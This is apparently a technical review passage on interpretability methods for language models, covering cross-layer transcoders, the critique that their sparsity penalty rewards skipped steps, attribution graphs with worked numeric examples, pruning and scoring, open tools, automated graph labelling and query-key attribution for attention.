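Suppose two features are each present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third feature present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with many arrows that only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would need three. In practice, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder described the whole model's activity with far fewer active features than 18 separate SAEs, but at large scale it needed about twice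 as much computation to reach the same loss.

A crosscoder of this kind reads every layer at once, so a feature's activation can depend on layers that come after some of those it reconstructs. Such a feature can't be a step in a computation that runs from early layers to late ones. Restricting each feature to read from one layer solves this problem. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) adds a further change, which is to predict what the MLP layers write instead of reconstructing the activations:

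| Network | Each feature reads | Each feature helps to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | one layer's MLP input | the MLP output of that layer |
| Crosscoder, basic form | activations at all layers | the same activations |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | activations at one layer | activations at that layer and later ones |
| CLT | one layer's MLP input | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

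Researchers can also train a crosscoder on several models or on several checkpoints of one model. The later discussion of emergent capabilities covers this use.

### How a CLT works

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the input to the MLP layer at depth $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ its output. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the features at each layer have the activations

$$z^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell})$$

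and the reconstruction of each MLP output is a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{\ell'}$$

A feature that reads at layer 3 of an 18-layer model has 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18. If the model amplifies a concept at each of those layers, one feature can account for all of the amplification.

Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimise

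$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert\,z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at one: $\tanh(0.1)\approx0.10$, $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$ and $\tanh(3)\approx0.995$. A strongly active feature therefore costs about one unit however strong it is, which makes the penalty close to a count of active features. The factor $\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert$ serves the same purpose as fixing the decoder columns at length one in an SAE.

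The factorisation into an activation and a fixed weight still holds. Leaving attention and normalisation aside, a feature $i$ that reads at layer $\ell$ contributes

$$z_i\,\Big(\sum_{k=\ell}^{m-1} d_i^{\,\ell\to k}\Big)\cdot e_j$$

to a feature $j$ that reads at a later layer $m$. The sum covers everything that feature $i$ has written before layer $m$, and it is the same for every input.

The drawback of a CLT is that it needs more decoders. For a model with $L$ layers, per-layer transcoders need $L$ decoder matrices, while a CLT needs $L(L+1)/2$. That is 78 instead of 12 for GPT-2 small, and 666 instead of 36 for a model with 36 layers. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer on GPT-2 small. Each of its decoder matrices has 49,152 × 768 entries, so the 78 matrices have about 2.9 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as GPT-2 small.

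Computation can grow more slowly than memory because only the active features' decoder vectors enter the sum. McDougall and colleagues report that with code that skips the inactive features, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, without this saving, training a CLT with 2 million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. They estimate about 3,800 hours for a CLT with 5 million features for the nine-billion-parameter version, trained on three times as much text.

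### How well a CLT replaces the MLP layers

Anthropic trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 features active per token. The error for Haiku was 21.7% with 235 features active per token.

Reconstructions with low error at each layer may still work poorly together. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, in which the CLT's reconstructions replace every MLP layer at once while attention runs as usual. This test is hard because errors in earlier layers distort the inputs to later ones, and the CLT wasn't trained on distorted inputs. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Per-layer transcoders with the same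 total number of features matched less often, and both kinds improved with size.

The 50% figure depends on how the researchers chose the prompts. They sampled passages from a public text collection, then kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80%. The upper limit removes tokens that almost any model would get right, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. But the sample leaves out every case where the original model was wrong, so it can't be used to check whether the CLT reproduces those mistakes. A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is also a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For that purpose, researchers use a local replacement model, which adds back the CLT's reconstruction errors for one prompt. The next section describes this model.

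In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the cross-layer transcoder reached a similar token accuracy, 59%, on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model.

CLTs also shorten circuits, as intended. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input tokens to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In the CLT, features that read at layer 1 replaced the seven-step Copenhagen chain.

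This advantage does not seem to come only from the extra parameters. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath presented results on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B from a collaboration of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. They measured the share of influence on the answer that runs from the prompt through features alone, without passing through reconstruction errors. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically so. Skip transcoders, a possible substitute that needs less compute, lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not improve this score.

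The advantage may be smaller still outside language. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two designs in an image model and found very similar accuracy when either replaced the MLP layers. Both worked well in place of late layers but degraded when they replaced every layer for every image patch.

### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

Merging seven Copenhagen features into one is harmless if the seven layers were only repeating the same computation, but misleading if some of them were doing something else. Ameisen and colleagues note that in the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT's circuit doesn't show this interaction, so if it happens in the original model, the CLT describes a different mechanism from the one the model uses.

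Critics of CLTs have since argued that the training objective rewards such omissions. Suppose a model computes B from A at one layer and C from B at a later one. A CLT that reproduces both steps needs one active feature for B and another for C. If a single early feature can detect the inputs that lead to both, the CLT can use that feature alone to write B at the first layer and C at the second.

The decoder norm in the penalty hardly changes this. Suppose every decoder vector has length one and $c\,z_i=1$. Two separate features then have a total penalty of $2\tanh(1)\approx1.52$. One feature with two decoder vectors has a joint decoder length of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt2)\approx0.89$. For a feature that writes to $N$ layers, the joint length grows only to $\sqrt N$.

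A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, but the penalty depends on the features active on each token, not on the size of the dictionary. A lookup table with a thousand entries incurs little penalty if only one entry is active at a time.

The critics tested the argument on a small network whose weights they set by hand, so that they knew the correct circuit. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four neurons,

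$$p_1=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad p_2=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad p_3=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad p_4=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second layer has one:

$$q=\text{ReLU}(p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4-1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$. If a and b are equal, both are zero. The four neurons therefore sum to 2 when both XORs are true and to at most 1 otherwise, and $q$ is 1 only when the sum is 2. The network needs both steps. Without $q$, it gives the wrong answer whenever both XORs are true.

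A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. A single unit can detect such a combination. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ equals 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but the second-layer transcoder read the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

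This proves that a CLT can match every output and still omit a step that the network depends on. It is weaker evidence that sparsity was the cause, because an average of only 1.25 of the network's own five neurons are active across the 16 inputs, whereas the CLT used about two features. The two counts are not strictly comparable, though, because the critics standardised the activations before training, so an inactive neuron no longer corresponds to a target of zero. Also, a table of all possible inputs is feasible for four binary variables but not for most text.

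### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, early layers should have more active features than they otherwise would, and late layers fewer. The critics trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number in the per-layer transcoders was similar across layers.

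Other CLTs show a different pattern. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that the number of active features generally rose with depth and dropped sharply only in the last few layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, from Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model by Alibaba. Its method ranks the features of all layers together for each token and keeps the top 360, so training determines how many go to each layer. The number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in layer 36.

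This distribution mostly follows how hard each layer is to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer ten features, the CLT failed to explain 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19, so the middle layers need more features. The early layers are the exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it is easy to reconstruct, which the researchers attribute to early features being able to write to all later layers with little penalty. The incentive thus seems real, but its effect in this model is much weaker than in GPT-2 small.

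The critics also traced 60 prompts through Gemma 2 2B with existing transcoders. With the CLT, nearly all of the positive contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily across the model. This comparison can't distinguish harmless merging from skipped steps, because a CLT feature's whole output counts towards the layer where it reads its input. A correctly merged Copenhagen chain would therefore also shift the total towards early layers. The two sets of transcoders also came from different teams.

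Their most specific evidence concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders attributed this to two groups of late features, one that promotes forms of the word "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls, so they were not specific to the licence. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

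The critics found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT, whose circuit ran almost directly from the tokens of the licence to "sell". A researcher using only the CLT would conclude that the model recites the licence from memory, while one using the per-layer transcoders would conclude that it relies on general grammar for much of the prediction and on memory for the rest. The suppression experiment favours the second account, since it changed the original model's output as that account predicts. But nobody knows the correct circuit here, and per-layer transcoders can also introduce steps that the model doesn't use.

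Goodfire's study of GPT-2 small also found features that resemble table entries. It revisited the task of predicting a war's final year, using a war that began in 1711. One feature affected the prediction only when the starting year's last two digits were 11, and another only when they were from 06 to 14. Neurons that earlier research had linked to the task covered much wider ranges. However, Goodfire chose the features by their influence on the 1711 sentence, which would tend to select features specific to that year.

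### Replies and possible remedies

One reader of the critics' argument replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the toy network values other than +1 and −1. With $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original network has $p_1=2$ and $q=1$, while lookup units of the form above all give zero, so the two disagree on this input even though they agree on all 16 training inputs. The critics answered that agreement on every input would still not be enough, since repeated addition and the multiplication taught in school are different methods that always give the same product.

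Another reader doubted that the middle step matters if a single layer could do the whole task, and thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The critics replied that researchers use a CLT to learn how the original model solved the task, and that the training objective makes such misses systematic. The licence example is a single case, so it can't show whether the misses are systematic.

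The most direct remedy would be to use the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors in the penalty, instead of the length of the joined vector. Writing to $N$ layers would then be penalized about $N$ times as much as writing to one, instead of $\sqrt N$ times. Lindsey and colleagues used such a sum for their crosscoders. But a reader who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This fits the shape of the tanh function, which is nearly flat for strongly active features, so a longer decoder adds little to their penalty.

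A different proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. Experiments with crosscoders suggest that this would reduce performance too. When Lindsey and colleagues limited features to a window of layers, performance moved fairly steadily from that of separate SAEs to that of a full crosscoder as the window widened, and no window size kept most of the benefit while using little compute.

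A direct edge in a CLT circuit does not by itself show that the model has no step in between. Until a remedy works, researchers can test a suspected shortcut in the original model by blocking what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should largely survive if both layers only reinforce the same feature, and break down if the later layer uses the earlier one's result.

### Openly available CLTs

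Anyone can now run such tests on small models. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, along with a training library from EleutherAI for researchers with few GPUs. In December, McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2, which has CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. These CLTs have 256,000 or 512,000 features and cover both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the models.

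In *CLT-Forge* (March 2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues released a library that covers the whole process, from training a CLT to labelling its features and drawing circuits. As a demonstration, they trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, using eight H100 GPUs. The activations for the 300 million tokens of training text would have filled about 20 terabytes, so they compressed them to about four.

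In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues brought the method to a larger open model by releasing a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLT has about 1.2 million features in total, and they write that the cost of training kept them from going further.

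## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer through the model

To explain a model's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for that prompt. They draw the computation of this local replacement model as an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the predicted token.

### Making the copy exact

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace the neurons of every MLP layer with CLT features. Attention heads and normalisation steps no longer compute anything new: each head keeps the attention scores recorded on this prompt, and each normalisation step keeps its recorded scale. Finally, at every layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, the researchers add back the part of the MLP output that the CLT failed to reproduce:

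$$\epsilon^{\ell}_{p}=y^{\ell}_{p}-\hat y^{\ell}_{p}$$

This error is a constant vector. Adding it makes every MLP output equal the original model's, so all later activations and the final probabilities are equal too. The only remaining nonlinearities are the features' activation functions.

Even a CLT with random weights would match exactly once corrected, so the exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good. With random weights, the error vectors would carry nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

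### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | the lookup-table vector of one token in the prompt | no |
| Feature | one active feature at one token position | yes |
| Error | what the CLT missed in one MLP layer at one position | no |
| Output | the score of one candidate for the next token | yes |

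A feature that is active at three positions appears as three nodes in the graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes output nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.

Each edge is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight. For a feature $s$ that reads at layer $\ell$ and a feature $t$ that reads at a later layer $m$,

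$$\text{edge}(s\to t)=z_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{k=\ell}^{m-1} e_t^{\top}\,P_{k\to m}\,d_s^{\,\ell\to k}$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell\to k}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $k$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $P_{k\to m}$ sums all the linear paths from the source's token position to the target's. Along each path, the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and each attention head multiplies it by $W_OW_V$ and by the recorded attention score. The recorded normalisation scales enter as constant factors.

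In the earlier numerical example, a feature contributed 2.4 to a later one along the residual stream and 1.6 through an attention head. If the head reads from its own position, both paths connect the same two nodes, so the edge between them has a weight of 2.4 + 1.6 = 4.

An edge from a token node uses the token's embedding in place of $z_s d_s$, and an edge from an error node uses the error vector. An edge into an output node uses the output token's vector from the model's output matrix in place of $e_t$.

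### Why the edges add up

A feature's pre-activation $h_t$ is the dot product of $e_t$ with the normalised residual stream. The stream is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and one error vector. Each attention output is a fixed linear function of the stream at the layer below, which is itself a sum of the same ingredients. Substituting layer by layer down to the embeddings leaves a sum in which every term starts from one embedding, one active feature or one error vector. The dot product with $e_t$ turns each term into an edge:

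$$h_t=\sum_s \text{edge}(s\to t)$$

Bias terms in a transcoder add a constant. If the attention scores could vary, several sources would jointly determine each score, so $h_t$ could not be divided uniquely among them.

The equation holds only for the prompt that supplied the frozen values, because another prompt has different attention scores, normalisation scales, errors and active features. Lindsey and colleagues, in their review of replications, call attribution graphs "execution traces" for this reason. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Because the attention scores are frozen, the graph also does not show why a head attended where it did, a gap the next section discusses.

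Researchers compute the edges by running one backward pass from each target node, blocking gradients at the nonlinearities and at earlier MLP outputs. The amount of computation therefore grows linearly with the number of active features.

### A graph worked by hand

An invented example graph has five nodes: a token T, a feature F that reads at the first layer, a feature G that reads at the second, an error node E for the first layer, and an output O. Tokens and errors count as having an activation of 1.

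| Edge | Activation × weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T → F | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T → G | 1 × 3.2 | 3.2 |
| F → G | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| E → G | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 |
| F → O | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 |
| G → O | 4 × 0.9 | 3.6 |
| E → O | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |

The edges into G sum to $3.2+0.2+0.6=4$, which is G's activation, and the edges into O also sum to 4. Without the error node, the sum for G would be only 3.4.

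Most real graphs are far too large to read like this. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes that matter most to the output, including those that act through other nodes. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total entering its target. In the example, G receives 80% of its input from T, 5% from F and 15% from E, while O receives 90% from G, 2.5% from F and 7.5% from E. A node's influence is the sum over all paths from it to the output, with the shares along each path multiplied together:

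| Node | Paths to O | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| T | 0.9 × 0.8 through G, plus 0.07 through F | 0.79 |
| E | 0.075 directly, plus 0.9 × 0.15 through G | 0.21 |
| F | 0.025 directly, plus 0.9 × 0.05 through G | 0.07 |

For a whole graph, with the shares in a matrix $M$, the influences come from $M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. A cut-off of 97% would remove only F here. The algorithm then prunes the edges in a similar way. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that also process images, uses a simpler rule that drops every edge below a fixed size. Because the influence calculation ignores signs, two large inputs that cancel each other both count as important.

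### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In the example, it is $0.79/(0.79+0.21)=0.79$. CLTs scored higher on this measure than per-layer transcoders of equal size in the comparison on GPT-2 and Llama.

The completeness score asks, for each node that has inputs, what share of them comes from something other than an error. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence, with the output counting as 1:

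$$\frac{1\times0.925+0.9\times0.85+0.07\times1}{1+0.9+0.07}\approx0.89$$

A pruned node counts as an error in both scores. Removing F lowers the replacement score to 0.72 and completeness to 0.85.

Completeness gives partial credit, whereas the replacement score falls with every error along a path. If each node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, 64% of the influence survives two steps back towards the prompt, but only 41% survives four. This helps to explain the scores that Ameisen and colleagues report for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both graphs come from the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each set of transcoders:

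| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Averaged over a larger set of prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs raised the scores most. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs more closely without giving better graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 skip transcoders further to match the model's final predictions, the divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

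The scores also show what pruning costs. With the default settings, it typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while explaining 20% less of the behaviour, as measured by completeness. The figures for one prompt, about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", show how the trade changes with the cut-off:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
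|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Sparser transcoders would also give smaller graphs, but Lindsey and colleagues found it better to achieve part of the reduction by pruning. They recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have.

Sometimes errors dominate a graph no matter how the researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Since error nodes have no inputs, the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

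### An invented acronym

Their main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym.

The graph's three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for outputting its first letter in the right place in the acronym. These promote features for outputting "DAG", which raise that token's score. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also contribute directly to the output. Some of the word features also have direct edges to the output, which represent information that attention heads carried there without passing through another MLP layer. "National" has little influence, perhaps because it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

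This short account leaves out most of the graph. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and reducing it to three paths takes two steps of human judgement.

Researchers first label the features. Those in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in late layers tend to promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label them, researchers look at the passages that activate them, the tokens they promote and the other features they connect to. Mistakes are common even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but when they checked it against every two-digit addition, they found that it represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

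They then group features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. For this prompt, it matters only that the word begins with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one. Feature splitting makes such grouping hard to avoid. No single feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on all twelve test prompts that the model completes with "during", so researchers have to build a general "say 'during'" node by hand.

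Researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction, but the kind of similarity they look for depends on the claim they are making. They also include some polysemantic features, such as one in a "Michael Jordan" supernode that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the athlete's name. A supernode diagram is therefore partly the researchers' interpretation, and someone else might group the same features differently.

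### Testing a graph's predictions

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether the effects match those predicted from the graph. In the hand-worked example, switching off F should lower G from 4 to 3.8 and the output from 4 to 3.72.

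A CLT feature writes to many layers, so researchers could count a change twice if they added it at every layer while the model ran. The original MLP layers would respond to the change at one layer and then receive it again at the next. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs recorded on the unmodified prompt and add the feature's altered contribution. They hold these outputs fixed and let the model compute the layers after the range as usual, except that the attention scores stay frozen.

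On the acronym prompt, the researchers multiplied the activations in one supernode at a time by −1. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter. The features for saying "DA" became less active when the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Suppressing the supernode for A as the second letter had a minor effect on the output. This supernode contains one feature, while the supernode for D contains six, and it affects the output through the "DA" features. Multiplying its activation by −5 had a larger effect.

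Some of these results are more informative than others. With attention frozen, changing a feature almost automatically changes the features it connects to directly, because the edge is calculated from the same vectors that the experiment adds. The effects on later features and the answer are the real test of the graph's predictions. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, and often had to push activations well below zero, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. A later section covers how well interventions and graphs agree.

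Replacing one supernode with another is a more specific test, because it should produce a particular new answer. Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found Texas features in the graph. They found California features for a similar prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activation. The most likely answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%).

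### Open tools

That experiment used circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes graphs, displays them for labelling and runs interventions. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led its development with Decode Research. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced its release on 29 May. Users can obtain a graph from a single prompt, without assembling a dataset. The library can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters on one GPU because it loads most of the transcoders' decoders from disk only when required. Gemma 2 2B runs on the free GPUs of Google Colab, an online programming service.

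The library needs transcoders for every MLP layer. By November 2025, these were available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now also lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

The interpretability website Neuronpedia offers the same method without programming. Visitors type a prompt, explore the graph in the browser, group its nodes and, for Gemma 2 2B, test the effect of changing them. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. Neuronpedia (2026) later added graphs that also cover attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had already presented such graphs for Anthropic's models.

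### Automating the reading of graphs

Software can now draw a graph in minutes, but a researcher may need one to two hours to label and group its features. Ameisen and colleagues tried standard clustering and found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. Several research teams have since proposed other automatic methods.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measure each feature's activity on four or five extra prompts that resemble the original, then use fixed rules to sort the features by where they are most active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is placed in the Texas supernode, and one that peaks on words such as "is" just before "Austin" is placed in "say Austin". For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 features of Gemma 2 2B in eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement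 score of 0.53. A manual grouping scored 0.70 and 0.30 but used only 21 features, so the higher scores don't show that the automatic groups are better.

Their swap experiments are stronger evidence. They tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's for all 2,450 pairs of US states. They also tested two controls, one using random features from the same layers and the other using the most influential features regardless of meaning.

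| Features changed | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 72.8% |
| Most influential features | 4.2% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

A swap counted as successful if any of several combinations of supernodes worked, after a search for the best strength. The random control had the same choice of combinations and the same search. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. All four tasks involve recalling facts in two steps, and Birardi and Paulo note that other kinds of task are untested.

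*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by their role in the circuit rather than by the passages that activate them. For each unit, it calculates how much each prompt token contributes to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributes to each candidate answer. It then clusters units with similar profiles, and language models describe each cluster and test how well the description predicts the profile. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted contributions to the answer better than human ones did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. The two were about equally good at predicting contributions from the prompt. The experiments used the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, not transcoder features, though the method could use either. A person still has to choose the number of clusters.

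The simplest approach is to give the whole task to a language model. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600. On 15 graphs that people had already labelled, the automatic supernodes scored at least as high for interpretability as the human ones in tests that also used language models. Those tests measure whether a group fits its description but don't show whether it is a real part of the mechanism.

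On 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given city, the method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the method missed them, and in the third the graph didn't contain them. Suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The method also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position, which human readers use.

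Patel and colleagues also used automation to search for behaviour nobody had thought to look for. They labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and another language model picked the ten most interesting. They read those ten and judged two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the text had not mentioned water, and when they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

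## Attention: the part that MLP transcoders leave out

An attribution graph built from MLP transcoders holds every head's attention scores fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. It also adds up the contributions of all the heads that connect two features, so a reader can't tell which heads mattered.

For some prompts, freezing the attention scores leaves out the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model chose B. Its attribution graph had a direct edge from features for "B" on the option's label to the output "B", and a graph for any other question with the answer B could look the same. The hard part was working out which option to copy, and the result was in the frozen attention scores.

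### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head's raw score for attending from position $t$ to position $s$ is the dot product of the query vector at $t$ and the key vector at $s$:

$$S_{t,s}=(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)=x_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_s,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

The softmax function then turns the raw scores for all positions into the attention scores $A_{t,s}$. (The head also divides the raw scores by a constant, left out here.)

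Suppose an SAE describes the residual stream at both positions, so that $x_t$ is roughly $\sum_i a_i v_i$ and $x_s$ is roughly $\sum_j b_j v_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations and the $v$ are feature directions. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{t,s}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. Each term pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. The factor in brackets is fixed for a given head, like a virtual weight, but it multiplies two activations, so the effect of either feature depends on the other. The edges of an ordinary attribution graph can't represent this dependence, because each has a single source. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a 2024 work on transcoder circuits, had already interpreted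 the query-key side of important heads.

Take an invented head for the multiple-choice question. At the final position, a feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" has activation 3 and direction $(1,\,0)$. On option B, a feature for "correct answer" has activation 2.5 and direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Let

$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (1,\,0)\,W_{QK}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=0.5\times0.8=0.4$$

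The pair contributes $3\times2.5\times0.4=3$ to the raw score. If the constant bias on the query side also has the value $(1,\,0)$, it adds $1\times2.5\times0.4=1$, for a total of 4. With no other contributions and no other tokens to attend to, the softmax gives:

| Situation | Raw scores for A, B, C | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 0, 1, 0 | 0.58 |
| Multiple-choice feature also active | 0, 4, 0 | 0.96 |
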